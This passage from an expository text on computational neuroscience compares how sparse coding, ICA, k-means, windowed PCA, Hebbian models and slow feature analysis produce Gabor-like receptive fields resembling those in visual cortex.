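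The five algorithms were chosen partly because they all learn sparse representations and had already produced Gabor-like filters, at least qualitatively. The comparison therefore can't show how common such filters are among learning methods in general, only whether examining the filters more closely reveals differences between methods that pass the loose test.

For vision, the patches came from the ten outdoor photographs of Olshausen and Field. The raw patches stood for the responses of rods and cones, and PCA whitening stood for the processing between the eye and the cortex. Each algorithm then learned from the whitened patches. Saxe and colleagues measured five properties of every learned receptive field:

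- its length
- its aspect ratio
- the spatial frequency it responds to most strongly
- the range of spatial frequencies it responds to
- the range of orientations it responds to

They made a histogram of each property and compared it with the histogram for simple cells in macaques. The score was the sum of the differences between the bars, averaged over the five properties.

They reported results for the best settings of each algorithm, which they found by training about 60,000 models and checking them against the recordings. Counting repeated runs, they trained an average of 4,000 models for each combination of algorithm and sense. To check for overfitting, they also chose the settings by the fit to one sense and tested them on the other two. The fits became slightly worse, but the successes and failures stayed the same.

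All five algorithms broadly matched the macaque data on every property except the preferred spatial frequency. Saxe and colleagues also fitted Gabor functions to the learned fields and calculated how many cycles of the wave fit into the window's width and length. The results fell within the range that Ringach had measured in macaques but varied less than his. All five algorithms missed the blob-shaped fields, for which both numbers are close to zero, and none was decisively better than the others.

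Because the settings were free to vary, the successes are fairly weak evidence for any of the algorithms. An algorithm that matched the cells badly at most settings could still do well at its best one, and choosing the best settings might have hidden a real difference between two theories. The failures are more informative because no setting removed them. They probably have a cause that all five models share, which might be the photographs, the whitening or the preference for sparse codes. Saxe and colleagues say their simple treatment of the stages before the cortex limits how well the models can fit.

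They also note that because they fitted the settings to the data, they cannot assess whether the resulting codes are efficient. An algorithm might describe how receptive fields develop and still learn an inefficient code. So even if one algorithm had matched the data better than the others, this would not have supported Barlow's theory of redundancy.

### Hearing and touch

For hearing, Saxe and colleagues trained the algorithms on a mixture of speech and natural sounds, represented as the energy at each frequency over time. In the models, as in recordings from auditory cortex, units tuned to higher frequencies responded to a wider range of frequencies, and the relation was roughly linear. But units in all the models responded best to sounds whose loudness varies slowly, whereas cells in the auditory cortex of cats respond best to an intermediate rate of variation.

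The touch data came from volunteers in blue latex gloves who grasped objects dusted with white powder, which marked where the hand made contact. From 1,248 grasps, all five algorithms learned receptive fields confined to one finger, with larger fields on the palm, as in the corresponding area of the monkey cortex. The ratio of excitatory to inhibitory area also matched the recordings well. Principal components of the same data typically spread over several fingers, so not every method produces this resemblance.

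These results make it less likely that the success in vision was specific to photographs. Experiments on "rewired" animals suggest that learning in the cortex is not tied to one kind of input either. When researchers redirected visual input to the auditory pathway of newborn ferrets, cells in the auditory cortex came to respond to oriented edges. Saxe and colleagues take this as consistent with a common learning algorithm, though they note that the rewired and normal cortices are not identical. Any of the five candidates could be that algorithm, so it remains unclear what the algorithm optimizes.

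### Changing the environment

Theories that agree about normal conditions can be separated by finding conditions where they disagree. Saxe and colleagues trained the same algorithms on abnormal input, though for a different purpose. In one experiment they imitated what kittens saw through goggles worn from the third week after birth. The goggles blurred almost every orientation except one, and the kittens' visual cortex later had far more cells than normal tuned to that orientation.

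To simulate the goggles, Saxe and colleagues split each photograph into waves, kept only those at the exposed orientation, and blurred the result slightly. They trained the models on a mixture of these images and normal ones, and the proportions were another adjustable setting. All five algorithms learned too many filters for the exposed orientation.

The five algorithms also agreed with one another on hearing and touch. Rats that grow up hearing a pulsing tone have an enlarged region of auditory cortex for its frequency, and when a tone was added to the training sounds, all five algorithms learned a disproportionate number of units tuned near it. After surgeons joined the middle and ring fingers of monkeys, many receptive fields came to span both fingers. The models also learned such fields after training on 782 additional grasps made with the corresponding fingers of the glove fused.

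This is evidence that experience can shape receptive fields during an animal's life, and against theories that they are fixed at birth. It does little to distinguish between the objectives. If nearly all the edges in the input have one orientation, any method that adapts its filters to common edges will learn many filters for that orientation, regardless of why it learns edges.

Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill (2013), in *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*, tried a wider range of abnormal conditions, all of which experimenters had studied in cats:

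| What the animals saw | Main effect on the cells |
|---|---|
| One orientation in both eyes | Too many cells for that orientation, more cells driven by both eyes |
| Horizontal lines in one eye, vertical in the other | Fewer cells driven by both eyes, each eye's cells tuned to what it saw |
| Nothing through one eye | Almost all cells driven by the open eye |
| One eye at a time, in alternation | Most cells driven by one eye, with equal shares |
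| One eye covered, apart from short periods | Near-equal shares, few cells driven by both eyes |
| Different parts of the scene, because of a squint | Normal orientations, few cells driven by both eyes |

They trained k-means, ICA and a "product of experts" on pairs of photographs taken from two viewpoints and filtered to suit each condition. A product of experts assigns each patch a probability by multiplying heavy-tailed functions of the filter outputs, one for each filter. All three models reproduced the main changes in every condition. In the alternating condition, for example, 89% of the units in the product of experts were monocular (driven essentially by one eye), compared with the 91% Hubel and Wiesel had found in cats. The match was looser with horizontal lines in one eye and vertical lines in the other, where 31% of the units were monocular, up from 17% with normal input, while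 one experiment on cats had reported 53%.

Hunt and colleagues found one clear difference between the models in these six conditions. When they covered one eye but allowed a little normal vision, the filters for that eye recovered well in the product of experts and k-means but only weakly in ICA. The ICA model's smaller size, rather than its goal of independence, could explain this result. It had half as many filters as the others, and Hunt and colleagues suggest that it may therefore have used them for the majority of its input.

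In the two conditions with restricted orientations, Hunt and colleagues left 10% of the training images unfiltered because otherwise much of the structure in the receptive fields collapsed. They suggest that the unfiltered images might stand in for structure that exists in the cortex before the eyes open, but say that this needs more work. Since real animals do have such structure, it would be risky to conclude from the match that learning from images accounts for all the structure in their receptive fields.

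Hunt and colleagues also generated images for which sparseness should have an unusual effect. They drew each pixel independently from a very heavy-tailed distribution, so most pixels were near zero and a few were extreme. The product of experts learned tiny spots instead of edges, even when half of its training images were natural scenes. Gaussian noise had a much weaker effect. If animals reared mainly with the heavy-tailed noise developed small receptive fields without orientation, that would support a role for sparseness, whereas normal edge detectors would be a problem for the theory. K-means differed somewhat from the other two models, since it learned many low-frequency fields when the noise and natural scenes were mixed, but Hunt and colleagues could not explain why.

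### How independent a witness is k-means?

One could object that these agreements are not a problem for sparse coding, because every algorithm involved is a form of sparse coding in a broad sense. Saxe and colleagues attribute the similar results to the fact that all five algorithms "attempt to find a sparse representation of the input while preserving information about it". Hunt and colleagues chose three models so that the outcome would depend on sparseness in general rather than on the details of one algorithm.

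The objection is largely right for k-means. The hard code has one active unit per patch, which is as sparse as a code can be, and the example with two sources shows that clustering finds the sources only when they are rarely active. The other models in Hunt and colleagues' study are also similar to one another, because the product of experts becomes ICA when it has as many filters as the input has dimensions. So the k-means result does not independently confirm ICA or sparse coding, and it does not show that Gabor-like filters can arise without sparseness.

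But the objection protects only a broad version of the theory, which requires just some tendency towards sparse codes. The filters do not show how sparse the code is, because a limit of one active unit produces much the same shapes as a gradual penalty on many active units.

The case for the broad version also lacks evidence that a drive towards sparseness is necessary. Hunt and colleagues argue that their results answer doubts about whether it is necessary or sufficient. The results do support sufficiency, at least when some normal images are mixed in. To show necessity, they would have needed to show that a method that adapts to the same images without favouring sparse codes fails to match the animals. The closest control in either study is PCA on the glove data, which did fail. However, PCA uses only pairwise correlations and forces its components to be at right angles, so it may have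 failed for reasons other than a lack of sparseness.

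## Principal components with a locality constraint, and oriented filters learned from noise

PCA is a better check than k-means on whether oriented filters require a drive towards sparse codes, because it uses only pairwise correlations. Researchers who confined the filters to a small region got edge and bar detectors from PCA, using random noise as well as photographs. The usual view, as Eichhorn and colleagues put it, is that PCA does not yield oriented filters, but this failure comes from leaving the filters unconfined. Wiskott (2021), in *Visual Receptive Fields*, counts the failure against the theory that simple cells compress their input linearly.

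### Why ordinary PCA produces waves

PCA finds the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, which are the patterns that the matrix only stretches or shrinks. Each pattern's stretching factor, or eigenvalue, is the variance of the data along that pattern.

Suppose the statistics of an image are the same at every position. The covariance of two pixels then depends only on the displacement d between them, so we can write it as c(d). In one dimension, multiplying the covariance matrix by the wave cos(kx) gives, at pixel x,

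Σ c(d) cos(kx + kd) = cos(kx) Σ c(d) cos(kd) − sin(kx) Σ c(d) sin(kd)

where the sums run over all displacements d. The last sum is zero because c(d) = c(−d). What remains is the original wave times a number, so the wave is an eigenvector, and the number is the power of the data at that frequency. The same argument works for sin(kx) and for waves in two dimensions.

For a small example, arrange four pixels in a ring, each with variance 1, and let the covariance be 0.5 between neighbours and 0.2 between opposite pixels. The components, before scaling to length one, are:

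- (1, 1, 1, 1), with variance 2.2
- (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), with variance 0.8 each
- (1, −1, 1, −1), with variance 0.2

The middle two components are a cosine and a sine. Their variances are equal, so any rotated pair, such as (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1), is an equally valid PCA solution.

The principal components of photographs also fill the whole patch. They are only approximately waves, because a real patch has borders. Power in photographs falls with frequency, so the lowest-frequency waves come first. Wiskott points out that waves with the same frequency but different phases or orientations have about the same variance, so PCA can mix them arbitrarily.

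PCA also does not favor small filters. In the earlier two-pixel example, a filter that used only one pixel had an output variance of 1, while the scaled sum of both had a variance of 1.9. A filter of fixed length generally gains variance by spreading over more pixels that vary together.

### A Gaussian correlation under a Gaussian window

A window that fades out towards the edge of the patch breaks the assumption that all positions are alike. MacKay and Miller, in *Analysis of Linsker's Simulations of Hebbian rules*, solved a case simple enough to follow by hand. The correlation between two points a distance d apart is exp(−d²/2C), and a point at distance r from the centre counts with weight exp(−r²/2A). The components are the patterns v that satisfy

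∫ exp(−|**r** − **r**′|²/2C) exp(−|**r**′|²/2A) v(**r**′) d**r**′ = λ v(**r**)

In words, multiply the pattern by the window, blur it, and the same pattern must come back, apart from a factor λ. (If we multiply the patches themselves by a window before running PCA, exp(−r²/2A) is the square of that window, and the components are v times the window.)

Multiplying one Gaussian by another makes it narrower, and blurring makes it wider. At one particular width the two effects cancel, and that Gaussian is the first component. The next ones are the same Gaussian times a polynomial:

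| Component | Pattern | Variance relative to the blob |
|---|---|---|
| Blob | exp(−r²/2R) | 1 |
| Two-lobed edge detector | x · exp(−r²/2R) | q |
| Three-lobed bar detector | (1 − x²/s²) · exp(−r²/2R) | q² |

Here R = (C/2)(1 + √(1 + 4A/C)), s² = A/√(1 + 4A/C) and q = 1 − C/R. The edge detector has less variance than the blob because the blurring makes its positive and negative lobes partly cancel.

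With C = 2 and A = 3, R is 3.65 and q is 0.45, so the edge detector has 45% of the blob's variance and the bar detector 20%. MacKay and Miller's computation on a finite grid, with the same ratio of C to A, gave 44% and 18%. With a much wider window, A = 300, q rises to 0.92, so the variance declines slowly and patterns with many lobes become nearly as important as the blob.

MacKay and Miller list a centre-surround pattern, 1 − r²/2s² times the Gaussian, as their third component, and do not list the bar detector. The centre-surround pattern has exactly the same variance as a four-lobed cloverleaf, x² − y² times the Gaussian, and subtracting the right amount of the cloverleaf from it leaves the bar. Davey, Grayden and Burkitt (2022), in *Emergence of radial orientation selectivity*, showed more generally that one can convert between the circular and rectangular versions of these solutions.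 So the Gaussian case permits a bar detector but does not favour it over a centre-surround filter. Real images can give the two filters different variances if, for example, they contain more horizontal and vertical structure than diagonal.

Each of these patterns is close to a Gabor function. An antisymmetric Gabor function, sin(2πfx) under a bell-shaped window, approaches x times the window as f approaches zero, up to a constant factor, so the edge detector is a limiting case of a Gabor function. The bar detector is not a limiting case, but a Gabor function still approximates it well. For C = 2 and A = 3, if we multiply the bar detector by exp(−r²/2A) to include the weighting of the inputs, its normalized dot product with the best-fitting Gabor function is about 0.94.

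As a set, the components are less like V1. They all have the same envelope, so a finer pattern has more stripes across the same area, whereas simple cells tuned to fine detail mostly have small receptive fields with only a few stripes. All the components are centred in the window, so covering the visual field requires copies of the window at other positions. There are only two independent edge detectors, one horizontal and one vertical, since a diagonal one is their sum. Sparse coding and ICA, by contrast, produce filters at many positions and orientations from one set of patches.

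### PCA on photographs, textures and noise

Sanger (1989), in *Optimal Unsupervised Learning in a Single-Layer Linear Feedforward Neural Network*, introduced a rule by which a network can learn the principal components one sample at a time. If output i is yᵢ = **w**ᵢ · **x**, the change in its filter is a small multiple of

yᵢ (**x** − Σ yₖ**w**ₖ)

where the sum runs over outputs 1 to i. The first filter converges to the first component, the second learns from what the first leaves unexplained, and so on. The dictionary update in sparse coding has nearly the same form, but here the coefficients are plain dot products.

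Sanger first trained eight filters on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels from a single photograph, without a window. The filters could compress each block from 512 bits to 23 with a squared reconstruction error of 4.3% of the image's variance. They also worked on a photograph of a dog that the network had not been trained on. He compared their shapes to the discrete cosine transform, a standard set of waves for compressing images.

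The second experiment used an artificial texture of short horizontal and vertical lines as input. This time Sanger multiplied each block by a Gaussian window with a standard deviation of two pixels. The four filters were a blob, a horizontal edge detector, a vertical edge detector, and a horizontal bar detector.

For the third, Sanger used random noise instead of a picture. He generated 64 by 64 pixels of it, blurred it with a Gaussian of standard deviation 3, and applied a window of standard deviation 6. This is the Gaussian case above with C = A = 18, so each step down the table should multiply the variance by 0.38. The first component should be the blob, the next two edge detectors, and the three after that the centre-surround pattern and two cloverleaves, or mixtures of them such as bars. Sanger found that the cross-section of his first filter resembled the receptive fields of cells in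 the retina, and that those of the third and sixth resembled simple cells. But many of the other ten or so filters in his set of sixteen matched no known receptive field in primate visual cortex.

Sanger argued that if cells' receptive fields have the shapes of principal components, they may also be optimal in the same way, meaning that no other linear code with as few outputs allows a more accurate reconstruction of the input. He did not claim that the visual system learns by his rule. Olshausen and Field's paper made the same argument from a match to a theory seven years later, with sparseness in place of reconstruction error. Sanger's argument also required him to assume that filtered noise is an adequate model of visual input.

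Hancock, Baddeley and Smith (1992), in *The principal components of natural images*, applied Sanger's rule to photographs on a larger scale. According to Wiskott, they used 20,000 patches of 64 by 64 pixels from 15 images, with a Gaussian window whose standard deviation was 10 pixels. The components resembled derivatives of Gaussians, which are closely related to the patterns in the table. *A statistical analysis of natural images matches psychophysically derived orientation tuning curves* (Baddeley and Hancock, 1991) describes the sequence of components as a Gaussian followed by horizontal and vertical derivatives of increasing order, including two bar detectors.

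Hancock and colleagues also found that the results from photographs did not depend on the scale of the images, which agrees with Field's point that photographs look statistically similar from any viewing distance. The window, rather than the photographs, therefore determined the size of the filters. By contrast, the components from images of text changed a great deal with scale, and one of them responded to the gaps between words, so the method can pick up structure specific to its input when the pairwise correlations contain it.

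These results are reproducible. Davies and Eglen (2020), in *[Re] The principal components of natural images*, repeated the study on the original photographs, and Eglen and Nüst (2020), in *CODECHECK certificate 2020-002*, record a separate run of the code that regenerated all the figures. According to the notes that accompany the code, *Reproduction of Hancock, P. et al, 1991*, all the main features reappeared among the first 15 components, but some later ones changed places, as we should expect when components have similar variances.

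Wiskott concludes that the first few components somewhat resemble simple cells, that the later ones do not, and that the window is important in making them look plausible at all. In all these experiments the researchers imposed the locality, either through the window or, in Sanger's first experiment, only through the borders of the block. Sparse PCA, which penalizes nonzero weights, would itself determine each filter's position, but the strength of the penalty would still influence the filter's size.

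### A network that learns from its own noise

In the three-paper series *From basic network principles to neural architecture*, Linsker (1986) had already obtained oriented cells without using photographs. His network has several layers, and each cell receives connections from a limited region of the layer before it. The connections are "local but initially random" and change by a Hebbian rule, one layer at a time. Linsker specified no preferred orientation at any stage and supplied no input from an environment.

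Only the first layer is active by itself, and its activity is random and uncorrelated between cells. But neighbouring cells in the second layer share some inputs, so their activity is correlated, more strongly the closer they are. If the density of connections falls off as a Gaussian, so does the correlation. The wiring thus turns noise into the structured input of the Gaussian case. According to *Receptive Field and Feature Map Formation in the Primary Visual Cortex*, Linsker found centre-surround fields after six layers of connections and oriented bar detectors in the seventh.

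MacKay and Miller explained why the rule produces different patterns under different settings. For the weights wᵢ of one cell, they write it as

dwᵢ/dt = k₁ + Σⱼ (Qᵢⱼ + k₂) wⱼ

where Q is the covariance of the inputs, k₁ and k₂ are constants, and each weight must stay between fixed limits. If both constants are zero, each component of Q grows exponentially at a rate given by its eigenvalue. The blob grows fastest, and all the weights end up at the same limit.

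A negative k₂ works against any pattern whose weights do not sum to zero. Linsker used k₂ = −3, which lowers the blob's eigenvalue from 2.26 to −17.8 in MacKay and Miller's computation. The two-lobed edge detector stays at 1.0 because its weights cancel, so it now has the largest eigenvalue, ahead of the centre-surround pattern at 0.66. The other constant, k₁, pushes all the weights in the same direction, which gives the centre-surround pattern an early advantage but does not affect the edge detector. With k₂ strongly negative, the cell therefore becomes an edge detector when k₁ is near zero and a centre-surround cell when k₁ is moderate. When k₁ is large, all the cell's inputs become excitatory.

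This analysis assumes that the pattern forms before the weights reach their limits. If it does, the two constants can determine whether a cell is oriented, even when its input statistics stay the same. MacKay and Miller add that Linsker's interesting cells depend on synapses that can be negative and on a constraint on the final proportions of positive and negative synapses. They say both may be biologically problematic.

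### On-centre and off-centre inputs

Miller's later correlation-based models avoid synapses that change sign. Each cortical cell receives excitatory input from both on-centre cells, which respond to light in the middle of their receptive field, and off-centre cells, which respond to dark. The cortical cell responds more strongly to light where on-centre inputs dominate and to dark where off-centre inputs dominate.

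Let c₁(d) be the correlation between inputs of the same kind at distance d, and c₂(d) the correlation between inputs of opposite kinds. Under a linear Hebbian rule, the difference between on and off weights grows as if the covariance were c₁(d) − c₂(d). If c₁(d) − c₂(d) is positive at short distances and negative at longer ones, its power can peak at a frequency above zero, whereas a Gaussian's power always peaks at zero. If the window is wide enough to hold at least one cycle of that frequency, the fastest-growing pattern is a set of alternating on and off stripes. Unlike Linsker's edge detector, this pattern does not need a constant to remove the blob, and it can have as many stripes as fit in the window.

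The model therefore predicts that such correlations exist among the inputs to simple cells before the animal can see, which can be tested without examining any filters. *Synapse-type-specific competitive Hebbian learning forms functional recurrent networks* reports that cortical cells are already substantially selective for orientation before the eyes open, and names spontaneous retinal activity as one possible source of the structure they need. Learning from photographs cannot explain this early selectivity. Miller et al. (1999) cite an experiment in which blocking retinal activity prevented the inputs from the two eyes from separating in V1 during the period when they normally do. This is evidence that activity shapes that separation, but it does not show what organizes orientation selectivity, which genes might specify in advance.

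A more recent model by Nguyen and Freeman (2019), in *A model for the origin and development of visual orientation selectivity*, starts with on and off inputs so intermingled that they largely cancel. Hebbian learning then strengthens one kind at the expense of the other at each location. The resulting cells are about as sharply tuned to orientation as real ones. But such tuning may not require learning. In the simulations of *Emergent Orientation Selectivity from Random Networks in Mouse Visual Cortex*, cortical cells receive input from randomly chosen cells with similar positions in the visual field. Small accidental asymmetries in these connections are enough to make a cell prefer one orientation if strong excitation and inhibition balance each other.

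### How much of the answer is in the window

One objection is that multiplying the input by a small round window already builds in much of what "Gabor-like" means. This is true of the filters' location and size, which PCA cannot find by itself, as its failure on whole patches shows.

The window and the correlation in the Gaussian case are both circular, so neither favours an orientation. An edge detector appears because it is the pattern with the most variance after the blob, and small differences between random starting weights or samples determine its orientation. The result also does not depend on a carefully chosen window. MacKay and Miller found that the components are qualitatively the same when the density of connections is flat.

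The window is also a reasonable assumption about V1. A cortical cell receives its direct input from the eye's pathway through a limited number of cells with nearby receptive fields, so a model that lets it collect signals from anywhere in the image is less realistic than one with a window. But if anatomy makes the filters local, a coding theory no longer has to explain locality, and finding local filters is weaker evidence for any such theory. The window is much harder to defend in an argument about what photographs are made of, because it is not part of the photograph and moving it moves all the components.

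Sparse coding still has an advantage over principal components, because it finds local elements without a window. The advantage is less certain for ICA, because Bell and Sejnowski got edge filters that ran across the whole patch until they used Olshausen's preprocessed images.

Windowed PCA, unlike k-means, does not depend on sparse data. It relies on the pairwise correlations that whitening removes before k-means or ICA starts. Brito and Gerstner (2016) point out in *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle in receptive field formation* that a linear Hebbian rule, which can perform PCA, has no feature selectivity on whitened data. Sanger's noise experiment had no sparse structure to find, because the noise was Gaussian and so the output of every linear filter was Gaussian too. His edge detectors show that a filter can become oriented without any drive towards sparseness, but they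 do not show whether a whole population of filters like those in V1 can arise that way.

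## Slow feature analysis: oriented filters from a goal about time

Slow feature analysis (SFA) learns functions of the input whose outputs change as little as possible over time, so unlike the methods so far, it depends on the order of the patches. Sparse coding, k-means and PCA would learn essentially the same filters if we shuffled the patches.

Slow feature analysis is based on the idea that the world changes more slowly than the signals that reach the eye. A small eye movement can abruptly change the light on a receptor while the objects in view stay the same. If an output changes slowly even though its input changes quickly, it probably depends on something lasting in the scene.

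### The objective and the steps

Let **x**(t) be the input at time t and yⱼ(t) = gⱼ(**x**(t)) the output of function j. SFA chooses the functions that minimize

Δ(yⱼ) = ⟨(dyⱼ/dt)²⟩

where the angle brackets are an average over time. There are three constraints:

- ⟨yⱼ⟩ = 0 (zero mean)
- ⟨yⱼ²⟩ = 1 (unit variance)
- ⟨yᵢyⱼ⟩ = 0 for every i < j (no correlation with any slower output)

The zero-mean constraint only simplifies the formulas. Without unit variance, the best output would be a constant, and without decorrelation, all the functions could be the same. Each function must also compute its output from the current input alone, so it cannot become slow by averaging over time.

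Berkes and Wiskott (2005), in *Slow feature analysis yields a rich repertoire of complex cell properties*, allowed any polynomial of degree two, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs and their products. The procedure is then:

1. Expand each input into a longer list. Two pixels become x₁, x₂, x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂². Subtract the mean of each entry.
2. Whiten the expanded lists.
3. Subtract each list from the next one in time, and compute the covariance matrix of these differences.
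4. Take the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector holds the weights of one function, and its eigenvalue is the function's Δ.

ICA picks the rotation of the whitened data whose outputs have the heaviest tails, while SFA picks the one whose outputs change most slowly. Berkes and Wiskott cite a proof that, for linear functions and a single time delay, SFA is equivalent to a version of ICA that uses correlations over time.

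### A drifting grating

Suppose a grating drifts across the patch at one cycle every 20 frames. A Gabor filter with the same orientation and spatial frequency has an output proportional to cos(2πt/20). A second filter, with its stripes a quarter of a cycle further along, has an output proportional to sin(2πt/20). Both outputs oscillate, but

cos²(2πt/20) + sin²(2πt/20) = 1

at every frame. This sum of two squares is the standard "energy model" of a complex cell, and since it is a polynomial of degree two, SFA can find it.

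A constant output would violate the unit variance constraint, so something else in the input has to change. Let the grating switch every 200 frames between this orientation and the perpendicular one, to which neither filter responds. If we scale each output to mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared change per frame is about:

| Output | Δ |
|---|---|
| One filter | 0.11 |
| One filter, squared | 0.21 |
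| Sum of both squares | 0.02 |

Squaring makes the output of a single filter change faster as a grating drifts past, because the square goes through two cycles for every cycle of the grating. If a second filter is a quarter cycle out of phase with the first, the sum of their squares changes only when the orientation does. Slowness therefore favours units that are selective for orientation and tolerate shifts in position, like the complex cells of V1.

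### Training on moving patches

Berkes and Wiskott made their image sequences from 36 photographs of natural subjects such as trees, flowers, animals and water. They moved a window over each photograph, shifting, rotating and zooming it at the same time, and rescaled the contents to 16 by 16 pixels. The movements were random, with standard deviations per frame of 3.56 pixels in each direction, 0.12 radians (about 7 degrees) of rotation, and 0.03 in magnification.

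The sequences had 250,000 frames. Each input consisted of two successive frames, so that units could become selective for motion. PCA reduced the 512 pixel values in each input to 100 components, which the expansion turned into 5,150. Berkes and Wiskott analysed the 100 slowest units. The outputs of faster units changed almost as quickly as the pixels, and their preferred stimuli began to lose their Gabor-like shape.

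Of the 100 units, 98 had a Gabor-like preferred stimulus and responded about equally to all phases of a grating. Physiologists measure this tolerance by drifting a grating across the receptive field and dividing the amplitude of the response's oscillation by the mean response. They classify a cell as complex if the ratio is below 1, and the highest ratio among these units was 0.16. The other two units responded to the mean brightness of the patch and to the square of that mean.

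Many units also had properties of real complex cells that the energy model lacks. Some stimuli suppressed them, and these stimuli were usually Gabor-like too. When the suppressing orientation was not perpendicular to the preferred one, it sharpened the unit's tuning. Nine units had a second peak in their response at the perpendicular orientation. Ten units responded less to gratings beyond a certain length, and seven responded less to gratings beyond a certain width. Some units preferred one direction of motion.

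The match was not perfect. Only two units were sensitive to both excess length and excess width, unlike in recordings from cats. Most units responded to a narrower range of spatial frequencies than many complex cells do, which Berkes and Wiskott attribute partly to the small patches and the PCA step. They mention that Hashimoto (2003) used a different algorithm for a similar objective and found few units resembling complex cells. They suspect that her patches were too small for the movements in her sequences, or that her algorithm stopped at a poor solution.

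The outputs had an average kurtosis of 12.85, compared with 0.42 for the inputs. Berkes and Wiskott conclude that the units gain the benefits of a sparse code without being optimized for sparseness. However, squaring a Gaussian variable gives a kurtosis of 12, so the high kurtosis may come as much from the squaring as from what the units learned.

### Noise images and other movements

To find out which features of the input mattered, Berkes and Wiskott replaced the photographs with noise that had the same 1/f² spectrum, and so about the same pairwise correlations, but no edges or objects. They used single frames as inputs and analysed the 50 slowest units. The results were almost identical to those from photographs. With all three movements, the preferred stimuli were again Gabor-like, and all but one unit tolerated changes of phase.

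Changing the movements had a much larger effect, with photographs and noise alike:

| Movement of the window | Preferred stimuli |
|---|---|
| Shifts only | Gabor-like, filling most of the patch |
| Shifts, rotation and zoom | Gabor-like, more localized |
| Rotation, with or without zoom | Circular patterns |
| Zoom only | Small spots at the centre |

Neither the circular patterns nor the central spots resemble V1 receptive fields. The Gabor-like shapes therefore came from the shifts and are not evidence about what photographs are made of. They are still compatible with the idea that V1 is adapted to how images move.

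In another control, Berkes and Wiskott mixed the 100 units of the main simulation by a rotation, which preserves their average slowness but not their ordering by slowness. All the mixed units had Gabor-like preferred stimuli and tolerated changes of phase, but some responded to several separate orientations and frequencies, unlike complex cells. Even before the mixing, four of the 100 units had no real preference for any orientation, although V1 does contain such cells. Neither fact was apparent from the preferred stimuli.

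### Why the images hardly matter

Sprekeler and Wiskott (2011), in *A Theory of Slow Feature Analysis for Transformation-Based Input Signals*, explain mathematically why noise works as well as photographs. Take an input that is a single number x, and let the movement add a(t) to it. The output is y(t) = g(x + a(t)), so by the chain rule

dy/dt = v(t) · g′(x + a(t))

where v is the speed of the movement. If the speed does not depend on the current input, then Δ = ⟨v²⟩⟨(g′)²⟩. For images, each kind of movement α has its own speed vα and its own operator Gα, which takes the place of the derivative. The slowness objective becomes

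Δ(g) = Σ ⟨vαvβ⟩ ⟨(Gαg)(Gβg)⟩

with the sum running over all pairs of movements.

Now assume that the movements leave the statistics of the images unchanged, so that a shifted or rotated image is as likely as the original. The best functions are then the solutions of

Dg = Δg, with D = −Σ ⟨vαvβ⟩ GαGβ

D depends only on the kinds of movement and their speeds, not on the images. The assumption is only approximately true of photographs. If it fails, for example because some orientations are more common than others, the images may influence the result.

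Sprekeler and Wiskott solved this equation for quadratic functions whose output does not change under shifts. (The only linear function with this property is mean brightness.) Each solution is a weighted sum of pairs of squares like the one in the drifting-grating example, with one pair for every orientation and frequency. If the image rotates steadily, the slowest outputs are sinusoidal, so the weights vary with orientation φ as cos(mφ) or sin(mφ), where m is even. Similarly, zoom makes them oscillate with the logarithm of the frequency, at a rate q. The slowness of the unit is

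Δ = ⟨ω²⟩m² + ⟨ζ²⟩q²

where ω is the speed of rotation and ζ the speed of zoom. A unit with m = 2 has one preferred orientation, and with Berkes and Wiskott's rotation speed the first term is 0.058. A unit with m = 4 prefers two perpendicular orientations, and the term rises to 0.23. The second response peak in some of the simulated units thus follows from the rotation of the window.

The theory, however, predicts gratings that fill the whole image rather than Gabor functions, because pooling over a larger area gives a slower output. In the simulations, the preferred stimuli fade towards the border of the patch. Sprekeler and Wiskott suggest, without proof, that this reduces the effect of new content entering there. Berkes and Wiskott expect larger patches to give larger preferred stimuli, as with PCA when there is no window. Their PCA step also limited the spatial frequency to about 3.5 cycles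 per patch, which is close to the frequency the units preferred. So the size and frequency of these Gabor-like patterns depend on choices made before learning.

Confining the movements to small regions would not necessarily produce localized receptive fields, because two distant regions of an image have equally slow features, and SFA can mix features of equal slowness arbitrarily. Sprekeler and Wiskott therefore think that localization probably requires a further goal, such as independence or sparseness.

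One proposed experiment could test slowness in animals. It would show rotating and zooming Gabor patterns at two places on the retina. Both places would receive the same set of images, but the patterns would rotate faster at one and zoom faster at the other. If cells adapt to make their outputs change more slowly, those exposed to slow rotation and fast zoom should become more sharply tuned to orientation and less sharply tuned to frequency. Sparse coding of individual patches gives no reason to expect a difference, because it ignores the order of the patches. Movement suitable for learning slow features may also exist before the eyes open. *Self-organization Of V1 Complex-Cells Based On Slow Feature Analysis And Retinal Waves* (Dähne, 2010) applied SFA to the waves of spontaneous activity that cross the retina.

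### Temporal coherence and simple cells

Linear filters like those of simple cells result from a different goal about time, which is to keep each filter's response strength similar from one moment to the next. In *Simple-Cell-like Receptive Fields Maximize Temporal Coherence in Natural Video*, Hurri and Hyvärinen (2003) propose this goal as an alternative to sparseness.

For an output with unit variance, the average squared change between two frames is 2 − 2⟨y(t)y(t − 1)⟩. SFA therefore maximizes the correlation between successive outputs. Hurri and Hyvärinen instead maximize

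Σₖ ⟨g(yₖ(t)) g(yₖ(t − τ))⟩

where τ is a short delay and g(y) is y² or log cosh y. Both versions of g ignore the sign of the output. A filter can therefore switch between strong positive and strong negative responses as an edge moves across it, which SFA would penalize.

In *Temporal Coherence, Natural Image Sequences, and the Visual Cortex*, Hurri and Hyvärinen took 200,000 samples of 16 by 16 pixels from natural video, with a delay of 40 milliseconds, and required the outputs to be uncorrelated with unit variance. The dictionary elements were oriented and localized and came in several sizes. In a quantitative comparison, they were similar to those from sparse coding.

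This goal is closely related to sparseness. If g(y) = y² and the delay shrinks to zero, the objective becomes the sum of ⟨yₖ⁴⟩, and maximizing that with the variance fixed also maximizes kurtosis. Bursts of activity also produce heavy tails by themselves. Suppose an output is Gaussian at every moment, but its variance is 0.5 for 80% of the time and 3 for the remaining 20%. Its overall variance is 1 and its excess kurtosis is 3.

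Sparseness and coherence over time are still different goals. Shuffling the frames of a video destroys its coherence over time but doesn't change the kurtosis, which measures sparseness. Hurri and Hyvärinen removed correlations over time from the video before training, and they ran control experiments on how their measure differs from sparseness. In *Computational Models Relating Properties of Visual Neurons to Natural Stimulus Statistics*, Hurri (2003) combines the two goals in what he calls "bubble coding", where only a few patches of cortex are active at a time but each stays active for a while. He acknowledges that such models only partly match physiological measurements.

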